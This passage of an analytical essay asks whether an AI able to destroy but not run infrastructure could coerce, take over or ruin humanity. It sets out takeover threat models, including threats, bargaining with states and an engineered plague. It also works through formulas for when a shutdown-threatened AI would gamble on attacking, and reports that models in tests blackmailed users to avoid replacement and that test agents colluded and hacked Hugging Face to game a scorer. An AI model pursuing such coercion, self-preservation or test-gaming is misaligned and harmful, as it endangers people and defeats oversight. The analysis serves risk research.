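Other writers expect machine industry to need human help at the start. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a future economy in which machines extract materials, assemble robots, and build new factories and power plants. People would have to help build the first general-purpose robots, so growth would begin fairly gradually. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) treats a machine-run industry beyond Earth, for example on Mars, as technically conceivable, but suggests that for most of the build-up it might depend strongly on Earth's economy for complex manufacturing, energy and equipment.

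An AI that destroyed first would cut off this help when it was most useful. Unlike an AI starting on Mars, it would have idle factories, full warehouses and a great deal of scrap, but these are valuable only to an AI that can use them. Byrnes's AI can rewire a solar panel, build a robot from salvaged parts and repair it when it breaks, and he expects it to work out chipmaking in time. These are productive abilities, even if they are tiny compared with those of the world economy. Without its two robots, the same AI could only keep running until its chip or solar panel failed.

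Even under this argument, an AI that could only destroy would ruin itself by killing the people who support it. But the argument shows that the AI might need very little else: a few thousand robots that can maintain and copy themselves, a source of power, and enough working chips to last until it can make more.

The AI might not have to build any of this itself. Zaccone and colleagues use an estimate of about 10,000 humanoid robots in 2025, all made by human industry, and a scenario with a billion by 2050. If people build that many robots, along with the factories and solar farms to support them, they could assemble most of an industrial seed for ordinary commercial reasons. If Byrnes is right about salvage, an AI could survive an attack on humanity well before robots could run all the mines, power stations and chip plants that Cotra's self-sufficient AI would need.

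## The view that threatening destruction would be enough

An AI that killed its workers and rebuilt from salvage would have to replace their labour, which could take decades. It could keep that labour if people obeyed it out of fear. In the third view, the AI leaves the power stations and their operators in place and threatens destruction if people stop cooperating.

### Schelling's power to hurt

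Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy during the Cold War, contributed most to the theory behind such threats. *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (Isegoria, 2026) reprints the original preface to his book *Arms and Influence*, which starts from the same imbalance between destroying and creating that Gould described.

Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* distinguishes taking something by force from making someone hand it over. An army seizing a hill has to be stronger than the troops defending it, whatever those troops want, but the power to hurt depends on what the victim wants. Causing pain gains the attacker nothing directly, so apart from sport or revenge, its only purpose is to make people act to avoid more of it. Unlike force, which succeeds when used, the power to hurt works best while the attacker holds it back.

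Force alone can kill people, drive them out or lock them up, but it cannot make them work. Schelling gave an example from unarmed combat. If a fighter knocks a man unconscious, somebody has to carry him to jail, but a "come-along" hold hurts only while the man resists, so he walks there himself. Applying the same reasoning to countries, Schelling thought the United States could certainly destroy a large part of Russia, but had almost no prospect of conquering it and using its economic assets unless it threatened disaster and the Russians complied.

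An AI that could destroy the world's systems but not run them would be in much the same position. It wouldn't need to know how to run a power station if it could frighten the operators into obeying it.

A threat works, though, only if the victims know what the attacker wants and believe that they will escape harm if they comply. Schelling points out that a person who faces certain death whatever he does has no choice to make. Complying must also be less bad for the victims than the threatened harm, so coercion is impossible when the two sides' interests are completely opposed. An AI that wanted only electricity could easily meet this last condition, but one that wanted people's help in replacing humanity would find it much harder.

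### Shulman's bargaining AI

Carl Shulman, who proposed the industrial seed, described in his 2023 interview with Patel how a threat could contribute to a takeover. His scenario begins after AI systems have secretly hacked the servers they run on, so their developers no longer control them. The AIs might then do best to wait while people keep building chips, robots and automated weapons that the AIs could later take over. Shulman introduces threats for the case where the AIs move early, perhaps because they expect newer AIs to replace them or people to discover them.

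At that stage people could still physically destroy the servers, and the large server farms are easy to find. But Shulman doubts that a government would be as willing to do so if the AIs had shown they could kill most of the world's population with a biological weapon. It would be dealing with something more like a nuclear power than a criminal.

The AIs next demand that people leave them alone while they build robots and other infrastructure that can survive without humanity. They promise to treat people well, but nobody can tell whether the promise is sincere. If people accept, the AIs use the time to stop depending on humans.

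A pause doesn't give the AIs workers, so Shulman suggests they could also offer advanced technology to countries that have fallen behind in AI, in return for labour and for server farms that the AIs control. They could warn each country that another might take the deal if it refused. Shulman compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which most of the fighters on the Spanish side were local people who resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later subjugated these allies too.

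Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army, although he could imagine an AI getting help by posing as a group of people. Shulman had already suggested that the AIs could provide some benefits immediately, which the other side could check. He replied to Patel that the AIs might also argue and negotiate better than any human politician. He expects them to combine persuasion with threats and bribes, and does not treat it as all-powerful.

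Shulman says the threat alone "isn't enough to takeover everything", though he thinks it would give the AIs considerable influence and deter many of the measures that people might otherwise take against them. An AI that could only destroy things would have to rely on the threat, whereas one that could design new technology but not manufacture it would still have something to offer its allies.

The ability to do great damage could also protect a base. Suppose AIs persuade or pay people to buy property where the AIs can run servers and factories. Outsiders might see that the site was gathering resources and doing some harm, but not know how dangerous it was. If the site could do enough damage in return, they might hesitate to attack it, as they would with many small countries. But people can cut off a base without attacking it. If the site bought its electricity and spare parts from outside,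 the AIs would also have to keep its suppliers working.

### Comply or resist

Patel also objected that governments might rather lose most of their population than lose all power to an AI. Shulman answered that refusing could mean certain death now, while complying would leave some chance that people could catch up with the AI or that it would keep its promises. The better choice depends on how likely these outcomes are.

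Suppose an AI demands that people leave its servers alone. If they resist, there is a 50% chance that it carries out its threat, which would cost them 80. If they comply, they lose 100 if the AI later takes over, and nothing if it doesn't. Let q be the chance of that later takeover:

Expected cost of resisting = 0.5 × 80 = 40

Expected cost of complying = 100q

If q is 0.3, complying leads to a loss of 30 and is the better choice. If q is 0.9, the loss is 90, and resisting is better. The two choices are equally good when q is 0.4.

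The AI can improve its chances by making its threat more believable or its intentions seem kinder. If people think the AI is only 10% likely to carry out its threat, their expected loss from resisting is 8, and they should comply only if the chance of a later takeover is below 8%. If they expect some copies of the AI to survive a strike on the servers and still have a 20% chance of taking over, their expected loss from resisting could be as high as 60, and they should accept a much worse deal.

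The example treats humanity as a single decision-maker, which makes the AI's threat look stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Shulman suggests that an AI might threaten to kill individual leaders that day unless they complied. A leader might then comply even if humanity as a whole would do better to resist. But if the AI threatens to kill everyone, each country has less reason to comply, because its people could still die if another country refused. Shulman's AI could avoid this problem by giving protection against a disease only to those who surrendered, so that each country's safety depended on its own choice.

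### Whether the AI would carry out its threat

The 50% in the example is hard to justify for an AI that still needs people. In the blog post *A Mutating AI Powered Virus*, geohot (2026) argues that if all humans died today, all the machines would stop working shortly afterwards. AI Impacts treats this dependence as a reason for the AI not to attack, but it is also a reason for people to doubt the AI's threat and refuse to give in.

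Nuclear strategists had the same problem, since a country that carried out a nuclear threat might destroy itself too. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling argues that such a threat can still work if the other side believes it. He cites a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who always carries explosives that would kill him along with anyone who tried to arrest him. The police leave him alone. The chemist explains that he is safe because they believe he would set off the explosives, and that carrying them would not be enough by itself.

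One way to create this belief is to give up the ability to back down. Schelling compares this to burning a bridge behind an army so that it cannot retreat. An AI might leave retaliation to a simple program that acts automatically if the servers go silent. But the program would deter only people who knew about it. A War on the Rocks essay on coercion by cyberattack quotes Dr. Strangelove's complaint that a doomsday machine is pointless if its owner keeps it secret. Proving that the program existed might also show people how to find and disable it.

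Whether the threat works also depends on what the AI demands. Schelling notes that when both sides want to avoid a disaster, the advantage often goes to the one that leaves the other with the last chance to prevent it. If the AI threatens to retaliate against a strike on its servers, people have that last chance, because they can prevent the disaster by not attacking. If it orders people to build a robot factory and they do nothing, the AI has to start the disaster itself to carry out its threat. Strategists call the first kind of threat deterrence and the second compellence.

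Keeping the electricity on falls somewhere between the two. The AI can threaten to retaliate if somebody cuts the cable to its data centre. But if a repair crew works slowly, or reports that it is still waiting for a part, the AI has no obvious moment to retaliate. It would have to supervise much work it did not know how to do, and distinguish sabotage from ordinary delays.

An AI might rely on a risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. Schelling observes that no government can guarantee its own restraint in a crisis. He writes that even if President Kennedy had promised moderation during the Cuban crisis of 1962, a single missile from Cuba might have set off an all-out war. People might give way to an AI because they feared that a confrontation would escalate out of control. This risk would be like the 10% threat in the example, which is frightening enough to win small concessions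 but not to make people accept a large risk of takeover.

Threats of smaller attacks would be more credible, because the AI could survive carrying them out. Schelling says that American tanks may be unconvincing in a riot because they threaten too much harm, and that a mildly electric bumper would be a more credible way to protect them. An AI that blacked out one city for a day would put little of its own power supply at risk, and could black out another the next week. But engineers would learn from each attack which weakness to repair, and a day without power is unlikely to make a government hand over its factories.

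Spreading copies of the AI across many places solves only part of the problem. Shulman points out that storing copies is easy because hard disks are cheap, but running them is harder. He imagines a model whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, take up 80 terabytes. A single copy would need about 1,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, although the AI could transfer many of its skills to smaller models. Scattered copies might survive an attack on the largest data centres and still be able to retaliate. But they would all depend on the same human economy, and if their retaliation destroyed it, they would all eventually stop running unless they had an industrial seed.

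### Whether either side could trust a promise

Lonergan and Poznansky say in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* (2023) that the hardest part of coercion may be convincing the target that it will be spared the threatened harm if it complies. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Coercion and Cyberspace* adds that giving in to one threat does not rule out further threats.

The possibility of further threats can reverse the answer in the comply-or-resist example. Suppose each concession gives the AI a 10% chance of taking over before it makes its next demand. If people were sure that the first demand was also the last, complying would cost them 10 and resisting 40, so they should comply. If they expected a second demand, which they would refuse, complying with the first would cost

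(0.1 × 100) + (0.9 × 40) = 46

People who expect an AI to keep making demands would do better to refuse the first one, as long as resisting is no harder now than it would be later. An AI that wanted only one concession would therefore have to convince people that it would not demand more.

Shulman's AI would find it especially hard to convince people that it would keep its promise. Its main reason to keep them alive is that it needs human workers, and it is demanding time to build machines that will replace them. An AI that intended to treat people well afterwards would make the same demand as one that intended to kill them, so people might not learn which they faced until it was too late to resist.

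The AI would have to trust people as well. During the pause, they could search for its copies, disconnect equipment from the networks it had broken into, or develop protection against its disease. No court could enforce the agreement. If the AI thought people were close to removing its ability to retaliate, it might attack while it still could. People would have a similar reason to strike before the AI finished its robots.

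### A plague without a threat

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares avoid several of these problems in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which includes a story about an AI that takes power without openly threatening anyone. According to SuperSummary's study guide, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that trained it and worries that people will build rival AIs. It wants to weaken human control but still depends on human infrastructure, so it looks for a disease that will let it choose whom to save.

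Sable secretly causes a pandemic in which a mild illness leads to cancer about a month later. The public already uses a smaller version of Sable, which can propose a personal cure after analysing a patient's genome for an hour. People devote every available AI chip to running this smaller version. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's population has died, and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. A year after that, the cancers return, and factories make humanoid robots to do the jobs of the dead. Johnson (2026) observes in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* that the disease makes people give AI more computing power while they themselves become weaker.

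People turn to Sable for help without knowing that it caused the disease, so it doesn't need to make anyone believe a threat or trust a promise. Even if they found out, they might not be able to stop relying on it, because patients would die if they shut down the AI that designed their cures. Sable wouldn't have to do anything more, which makes this punishment for resisting more credible than a threat that an AI still has to decide whether to carry out.

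The story requires much more than the ability to destroy. Sable can design cures, and robots are ready to take over human jobs before too many workers have died. Without those robots, the same deaths could have left its data centres short of electricians and spare parts. People must also have no other way to design cures. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares offer the plague as one possible scenario, not as a prediction. They argue that a superintelligent AI would find some way to win. An AI good only at destruction might not find a way to make people need it.

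The book also suggests a simpler way for AIs to gain a great deal of leverage over people, which is to hack the systems that control critical infrastructure (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). Governments have been hacking one another for decades, so there is some evidence on how often such attacks make an opponent give way.

### How often cyberattacks have worked as coercion

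In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, a US think tank, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 11 of them, or 4%, appeared to produce even a temporary political concession. In all 11 cases, the attacker also used other kinds of pressure, such as negotiations, economic sanctions or military threats. Most of these cases involved long-running American efforts against foreign spying, usually by China or Russia.

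An earlier analysis gave a slightly higher figure. *Cyber Strategy* (Valeriano, 2018), the abstract of a talk about the research, reports that disruption, espionage and attacks meant to degrade an opponent's systems all usually fail to produce concessions. A Comment Central review of the resulting book quotes a success rate of 5.7% across 192 episodes and calls the claim misleading. That rate also amounts to 11 successes, so the two percentages differ because the analyses counted different numbers of operations, and the earlier figure does not independently confirm the later one.

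These rates are a poor measure of how well a serious threat would work, because many of the operations were not serious threats. Most involved espionage or limited disruption, such as overloading a website. Only 40 of the 272 operations (about 15%) tried to degrade or destroy part of the target's networks. Even if all 11 concessions had followed these operations, their success rate would have been only about 28%.

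Governments have also seldom tried the form of coercion that Schelling describes. Hodgson, Ma and colleagues (2019), in a study for the research organisation RAND, examined cyber operations by Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. They found that cyber coercion is unlikely to succeed and that states rarely combine a distinct threat with a clear demand, which makes it hard for victims to know how to comply.

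Lonergan and Poznansky give several other reasons for the failures. The victim may not know who is responsible, and most of the damage is limited and reversible. A government that announces an attack in advance may lose its access, because the target can look for the weakness and fix it. An attacker that chooses a cheap tool may also reveal that it is unwilling to pay for a stronger one, which gives the target more reason to hold out. Lonergan co-wrote an earlier study of the problem, *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2017), under her earlier name, Erica Borghard.

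Wars haven't given the idea much more support. Kostyuk and Zhukov wrote in *Invisible Digital Front* (2017) that concern was growing about the use of cyberattacks to coerce opponents in wartime, but that there was little evidence they had yet made a difference. In a Carnegie Endowment paper on Russia's cyberattacks against Ukraine, Wilde describes an apparent strategy of attacking civilian society to wear down its will. He doubts that this was useful, and cites the political scientist Robert Pape's finding that hurting civilians hardly ever coerces a government.

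Physical and economic pressure often fails as well. Lonergan and Poznansky point to Germany's bombing of London, America's bombing of Vietnam and years of sanctions against North Korea. People may rally behind their government when an enemy hurts them. The Elcano paper suggests that people also resist because they dislike losing what they already have.

The War on the Rocks essay that quotes Dr. Strangelove is more optimistic that cyber coercion can work. It accepts that an attacker cannot coerce anyone with a capability it keeps secret, but proposes ways around this. It argues that cyber operations coerce by harming the target and destabilising its leaders until backing down becomes less painful than holding out. This could happen if the harm grew faster than the target could limit it, but the typical operation in Valeriano and Jensen's data was never meant to do that.

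### What carries over to an AI

None of this research shows how governments would respond to an AI that could kill most of their citizens. The 4% figure comes mainly from cases of spying and minor disruption, so it is a poor estimate of the chance that Shulman's scenario would succeed. It is better evidence about an AI that can break into networks but causes only damage that people know how to repair.

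Such an AI could state its demands more clearly than most government hackers have done. But doing so would reveal that a hostile AI existed, and people could start disconnecting servers and searching for its copies. If it named the grid it intended to attack, the operators could look for its way in. A large supply of undiscovered software flaws would help it repeat the attack, although each use would risk revealing one.

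The AI might also lack the other kinds of pressure that accompanied all 11 successes. A government can impose sanctions or move troops, and can offer to stop. A destroy-only AI has no economy or army, so it would need human allies to apply that pressure. The AI's offers to rival states in Shulman's scenario are therefore more important than they first appear. If those states refused, the AI would have to rely on attacks that might cut off its own electricity. If it spared the power stations that supplied it, people could see which ones it needed.

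An AI might threaten destruction even if such threats rarely succeed. Lonergan and Poznansky argue that governments often use coercion without expecting it to work, because they lack better options, and that failed attempts can still do serious damage. An AI that expected its developer to delete it could also lack better options. If people refused its demands and it carried out its threat, it might destroy both their power and its own.

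## The view that humanity can lose even if the AI gains nothing

In the fourth view, humanity could lose its future to an AI that gains nothing from the attack, so proving that the AI could not win doesn't make people safe. An AI that depends on people has a good reason not to destroy them, but this protects them only if the AI acts on it. A threat that fails and ruins both sides is one case of this wider danger.

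An AI might destroy the world's systems without gaining anything, for any of four reasons. It might not care whether it survives, or its goals might cover only the time before the damage affects it. It might wrongly believe that it can rebuild what it destroys. Or it might understand the danger and take the risk anyway, because its alternatives look worse.

### Indifference, short goals and mistakes

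People might deliberately create an AI that is indifferent to its own survival. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that at least some people will misalign advanced AIs on purpose, as the creators of ChaosGPT did shortly after the launch of GPT-4, when they gave a program built on that model the goal of destroying humanity. The program made no progress. A more capable AI with the same goal would still have to survive long enough to achieve it, so it might protect its power supply for a while, though perhaps not for very long if it only had to cause a collapse.

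The danger that an AI will destroy the systems it runs on comes from goals that really do end, because the AI has no use for electricity after the goal ends. Some goals last longer than they seem to. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* considers an AI that wants only the reward signal its developers use in training. Such an AI could get far more reward by taking control of the signal, and would then want to keep it flowing indefinitely. It would need electricity and spare parts, and would have to stop people from switching it off, so it would wait for a workable takeover plan before acting. It would have as much reason as any AI to avoid destroying the systems that keep it running.

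An AI might wrongly conclude that it could rebuild industry, even if it were right about almost every skill required. Suppose that rebuilding takes 200 separate skills, and that the AI has a 99.5% chance of having mastered each one. If the chances are independent, the chance that it has mastered all of them is only about 37%. An AI that judged the plan by its confidence in each skill would badly overestimate the plan's chance of success.

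### Striking before it is too late

The gamble is harder to dismiss, because an AI need not be careless or confused to take it. In his interview with Patel, Shulman said an AI might move early because it expects to be replaced or discovered. If such an AI waited while people built robots and factories, it would not be there to use them.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 5% chance of lasting until it is self-sufficient if it waits, and that it would then certainly win. If it strikes now, it has an 8% chance of seizing power and keeping itself running. An AI that cares only about winning will strike, even though it has a 92% chance of failing. Suppose also that people stop three-quarters of the failed strikes with limited damage, and that the rest destroy industrial society and the AI with it. The strike then has a 23% chance of ending in ruin, almost three times its chance of success.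 An AI could therefore attack even if it agreed with everything AI Impacts says about its dependence on people.

Some evidence suggests that the prospect of replacement can lead an AI to do harm. Salib, in a commentary for Lawfare, describes tests that the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025. In simulations, nearly all of the 16 leading AI models tested were willing to harm their users, by blackmailing them or even letting them die, to avoid shutdown or replacement. The situations were contrived and the models are now old, so the results show that the motive can arise but not how often it would outweigh other motives.

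Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an attack would pay. His AI earns a reward r in every period that it keeps running, and people have a probability p of shutting it down in each period. It values the next period's reward at a fraction γ of this period's. If it cooperates, its expected total reward is

r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

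If it attacks, it pays a one-off cost C and is then safe for good, which is worth

γr / (1 − γ) − C

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth about 50r to the AI, and attacking is worth 99r minus what the AI loses by attacking. A patient AI therefore has a strong incentive to attack even when the risk of shutdown is small.

Saklakov assumes that the attack always succeeds, which leaves out the failures that matter here. To include them, suppose that the attack succeeds with probability s, that the AI gets nothing if it fails, and that attacking does not itself reduce the AI's payoff. The AI gains by attacking when s times 99r is more than it expects from cooperating.

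| Chance of shutdown in each period | Chance of success above which attacking pays |
|---|---|
| 1% | 51% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

An AI that considers itself fairly safe from shutdown needs better than even odds of success to attack, whereas one that expects people to shut it down soon will accept a very poor chance. Suspicion can make an attack more likely by raising the chance of shutdown, which makes even worse gambles attractive to the AI, as the table shows. Saklakov proves that if an AI loses nothing by attacking, no stable peace is possible between it and a rational human authority, which will try to shut it down first.

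### What could make the AI wait

In the example with the 8% chance, the AI cares only about winning, so a ruined world is no worse for it than an intact one in which people have replaced it. A small change to its goals would reverse the decision. An AI that wanted paperclips, for instance, might place some value on a world where people went on making them without it. With these numbers, it would do better to wait if it valued an intact world run by people at more than about 12% of the value of a takeover.

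The AI might also hope that a later AI will achieve its goals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses misaligned AIs that arrive too early to have much chance of taking over. One of these might prefer to help a later AI that happened to share its goals. In the example, the early AI would prefer this if it thought that, should it not survive, such a successor would have just over a 3% chance of winning. Redwood Research doubts that early AIs can rely on a successor sharing their goals, because two misaligned AIs may well want different things and a developer could deliberately vary the training.

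The post also describes an AI in 2028 that wants to take power but never tries. It finds several security holes in its data centre, but none seems promising enough to justify the risk of getting caught. This is plausible if the AI still has something to lose by getting caught, such as its chance to sabotage safety research, but less convincing if it expects to be deleted whatever it does.

Redwood Research proposes that developers give such AIs something to lose by promising to fund a foundation that would further an AI's interests if it reveals its misalignment and doesn't attempt a takeover. Suppose the AI values the payment at a tenth of a takeover. With an 8% chance of taking over, it would accept only if it were more than 80% sure that people would pay, but with a 1% chance it would need to be only a little more than 10% sure. Redwood Research aims the proposal at AIs with no more than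 about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future, and considers the credibility of the promise the main difficulty. The deal is therefore most likely to work with the AIs that are least likely to win, which may include some that can already do great damage.

### How far the reassuring replies reach

Saklakov's formulas support the reply from AI Impacts that an AI without long-term goals has less reason to attack. If the AI values the next period's reward at half of this period's and has a 1% chance of shutdown, cooperating is worth about 2r, while even a certain victory is worth at most r. The reply doesn't cover the gambler, which attacks because it has long-term goals, an AI that is mistaken about its ability to rebuild, or an AI whose maker has told it to destroy.

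Even for an AI with short-term goals, the reply depends on the AI gaining something by behaving well. An AI with an impossible task gains nothing by cooperating, and it may do harm merely because harm offers some hope of finishing the task.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that none of his team's scenarios for human extinction could happen by accident. An AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective and be able to keep operating without human support so that it could kill the survivors. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing a smaller goal. But Vermeer's team did not count the collapse of society as extinction, and it studied whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. An AI that attacks in a gamble for power could cause such a collapse without intending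 to, and collapse is much easier to cause than extinction.

### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They drew on the messages the agents sent one another and on records of the agents' reasoning.

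The agents were taking a hacking test in which many tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got them. They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face.

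Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as seeking the scorer's code, information about it or access to it, and this was the main motive for about 60. About 30 others mainly sought solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, but nothing in them suggests a plan to rule anything after the test.

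This is evidence that AIs can do serious harm without a long-term plan. It also shows how a false belief can cause harm that benefits nobody. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got their answers, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

Some agents also reasoned much like the gambler. Many believed they had spoiled their own chances by seeing an answer too early, which made them easier to recruit when other agents pressed them to run risky experiments that could end their own attempts. One agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that had proposed some of these experiments later backed out of a harder one. According to its reasoning, which Cotra reads out in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, it saw little to learn and a risk of more than 10% of spoiling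 its own result.

Although the agents' goals ended with the test, their projects ran for days, and some might have taken weeks. Cotra points out that earlier cheating by AI agents typically played out over minutes or hours. The agents also gathered general resources, such as better internet access, that might help with whatever came next. She calls this a sign of the drive for power that many AI safety researchers expect from goal-directed systems. When the agents were sorted by motive, the results partly supported her, since 66 of the 100 showed an interest in shared infrastructure or credentials.

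But breaking into a company is very different from killing millions of people. One agent realised it could delete or restart Hugging Face's servers and chose not to because of the ethical risks, although it kept using stolen access. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this manipulative. Wijk and colleagues found that such scruples rarely limited what the agents did, so they offer little reassurance. The investigation's agreed scope excluded the question of whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances. The attack also did not threaten the power stations or chip supply that keep AI running, so we cannot tell from it whether dependence on people would have restrained the agents.

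### Whether ruin without a winner is disempowerment

An AI that destroys the world's systems but gains nothing has not taken over, and one could argue that it hasn't disempowered humanity either, because nobody rules the survivors. Villagers who grow their own food after a collapse might have more say over their daily lives than city residents under an AI autocrat.

Disempowerment, as defined here, concerns humanity's collective ability to steer its future. People in scattered villages with no contact between them can't agree on a law, stop an epidemic or decide what to do about the climate. They have lost that ability whether or not an AI has gained it. Destroying the world's systems therefore counts as disempowering humanity if the loss lasts, and the clearest case is one where everyone dies and the machines then stop.

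People who worry only about takeover would watch for AIs that are becoming able to do without humans or secretly gathering the means to rule. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra says she would worry about another jump in the scale of AI misbehaviour, cooperation between agents, the ambition and length of their goals, or their deceptiveness. She fears such a jump could lead agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company and eventually take it over. An AI that cannot run a power station and has no plans beyond next week would look fairly safe by most of these measures.

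An AI's inability to run the world's systems offers much less reassurance against ruin than against takeover. The more important warning signs for ruin are access to systems that could cause mass harm, together with indifference to its own survival, overconfidence about untested skills, or a belief that it has nothing left to lose. Some of these depend on how people treat the AI. A developer that schedules a model's deletion, or gives it a task it cannot complete, may increase the danger without making the model more capable.

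## How much lasting damage attacks on infrastructure do

An AI that attacks with nothing to gain can ruin humanity only if the damage lasts. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that damage from cyberattacks is usually temporary. Shutting down a power grid or closing airports could cost the victims a great deal, but he expected people to fix most such damage quickly and fairly cheaply.

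Gartzke argues that network attacks change the balance of power only if the attacker exploits them by other means, so they mostly help countries that already have strong armed forces. American officials were then warning of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", and he compares such an attack with the real one. Japan bombed the US fleet in 1941 to gain time to seize the oil fields of Southeast Asia and fortify what it had taken. Gartzke imagines that the Japanese planes had instead carried "delay bombs", which disabled ships for hours, days or possibly weeks and then wore off. Japan would have started a war with the United States and soon faced an undamaged fleet. Such an attack would have made sense only if Japan used the interval to do something permanent, such as invade.

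Much of this argument is about motive. Gartzke points out that almost anyone could hurt a stranger in the street, but people seldom do because they would gain nothing by it. This offers little reassurance about an AI that is indifferent to its own survival or has decided to gamble. His claim about repair matters more here because it would hold whatever the attacker wanted.

Gartzke had human attackers in mind, however, and their skill and endurance are limited. He calls network attacks "use and lose" weapons because each one reveals a weakness that defenders can then fix. A team of hackers may need months to prepare the next attack. An AI that found new weaknesses faster than people fixed the old ones could strike again the next day, and its copies could attack thousands of targets at once. Even if each outage were temporary, the power might never stay on for long. Gartzke allows for this,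 since he says his conclusion would fail if attackers found a way to do permanent harm. He also assumes that a victim's suppliers and repair crews are still working, as they were in every case he could draw on.

Lucas Kello argued in the same issue of *International Security* that judging these weapons by the standards of war missed their importance. *Correspondence*, a later exchange in the journal, quotes his view that they add to the kinds of harm that are possible between war and peace. But a wider range of harms doesn't mean that the harm lasts longer, and the attacks that have done the most damage are a better guide to how long it lasts.

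### What the worst network attacks did

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Power returned within about six hours, because the companies sent crews to the substations to switch it back on by hand. The hackers had also wiped computers and ruined some of the devices that linked the control rooms to the substations. More than two months later, the control rooms were still not fully working and staff were operating switches manually. A grid with fewer crews, or with equipment that could not be operated by hand, might have been without power for much longer.

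A year later, hackers attacked one transmission station near Kyiv. The city lost about a fifth of its usual power for a little over an hour, until engineers again took manual control. The security company Dragos concluded in 2019 that the attackers had probably also wanted to physically damage the station's equipment, and that their own mistakes had prevented it. An AI might not make the same mistakes, so the short outage supports Gartzke's argument less than it seems to.

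The US government has charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks. The hackers could turn off Ukraine's power from another country, but they could not have run its grid from there. Russia has many engineers who can run a grid, but the hackers had no crews in Ukraine to clear fallen lines or replace worn-out parts.

Stuxnet, a program that the United States or Israel apparently created, destroyed machines at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. In late 2009 and early 2010 Iran removed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, which outside analysts think Stuxnet had broken. Iran soon installed replacements, and according to international inspectors' figures, the plant produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. Some American officials believed that the attack had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years, which could be true if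 output would otherwise have risen faster, but other experts doubted it.

Stuxnet's makers could probably have run a plant like Natanz if they had occupied it. They reportedly tested the program on centrifuges of the same type, and they had to understand the machines well to damage them in ways the operators would mistake for ordinary faults. Precise physical sabotage may therefore require some of the same knowledge as running a plant. An AI that had learned enough to do it across many industries would be closer to being able to run them than a destroy-only AI is supposed to be.

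NotPetya, which the US and British governments also blame on the Russian military, required no such knowledge. It began spreading through Ukrainian accounting software in June 2017 and wiped computers at companies around the world. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and took about ten days to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. During that time, its staff handled about 80% of the normal cargo volume by hand. The drug maker Merck had to borrow doses of one vaccine from a US government stockpile.

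The attackers behind NotPetya could not have run a shipping line or a vaccine factory. They could not even have undone their own damage, because the malware demanded a ransom but gave victims no working way to recover their files. NotPetya is the closest of these cases to a destroy-only capability, and most of its victims were working again within weeks. Luck helped Maersk, which rebuilt its network from a copy of essential data in its Ghana office. The copy survived because a power cut had taken the computer offline before NotPetya reached it.

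### What missiles did to Ukraine's grid

Russia began a sustained campaign of missile and drone strikes on Ukraine's power system in October 2022. The International Energy Agency estimates that in 2022 and 2023 about half of Ukraine's generating capacity was occupied, damaged or destroyed, and about half of its large substations were damaged. Ukraine still repaired enough of the system to resume exporting electricity in April 2023, six months after the strikes began.

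Russia then concentrated on power stations, which take longer to repair. In June 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that strikes had destroyed nine gigawatts of capacity, half of the previous winter's peak demand of 18 gigawatts. That September the IEA warned that Ukraine could be as much as six gigawatts short that winter. Crews restored some of the damaged units, but Russia kept attacking, and in January 2026 Zelensky declared a state of emergency in the energy sector.

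Repeated attacks can undo repairs, as happened in Kyiv that month. A strike on 9 January cut off heating to about 6,000 apartment buildings, roughly half of those in the city. Crews reconnected most of them within days. On 20 January another strike cut off more than 5,600 buildings, most of which crews had only just reconnected.

Ukraine relied heavily on other countries for its repairs. They sent transformers and generators, and Lithuania gave an entire retired power station. Ukraine had connected its grid to the European grid in March 2022, so it could import some of the power it could no longer generate. Air defences and concrete shelters protected some of the equipment, and repair crews kept working although the war has killed more than a hundred energy workers. If an AI attacked every country at once, none of them could count on imported power or donated parts.

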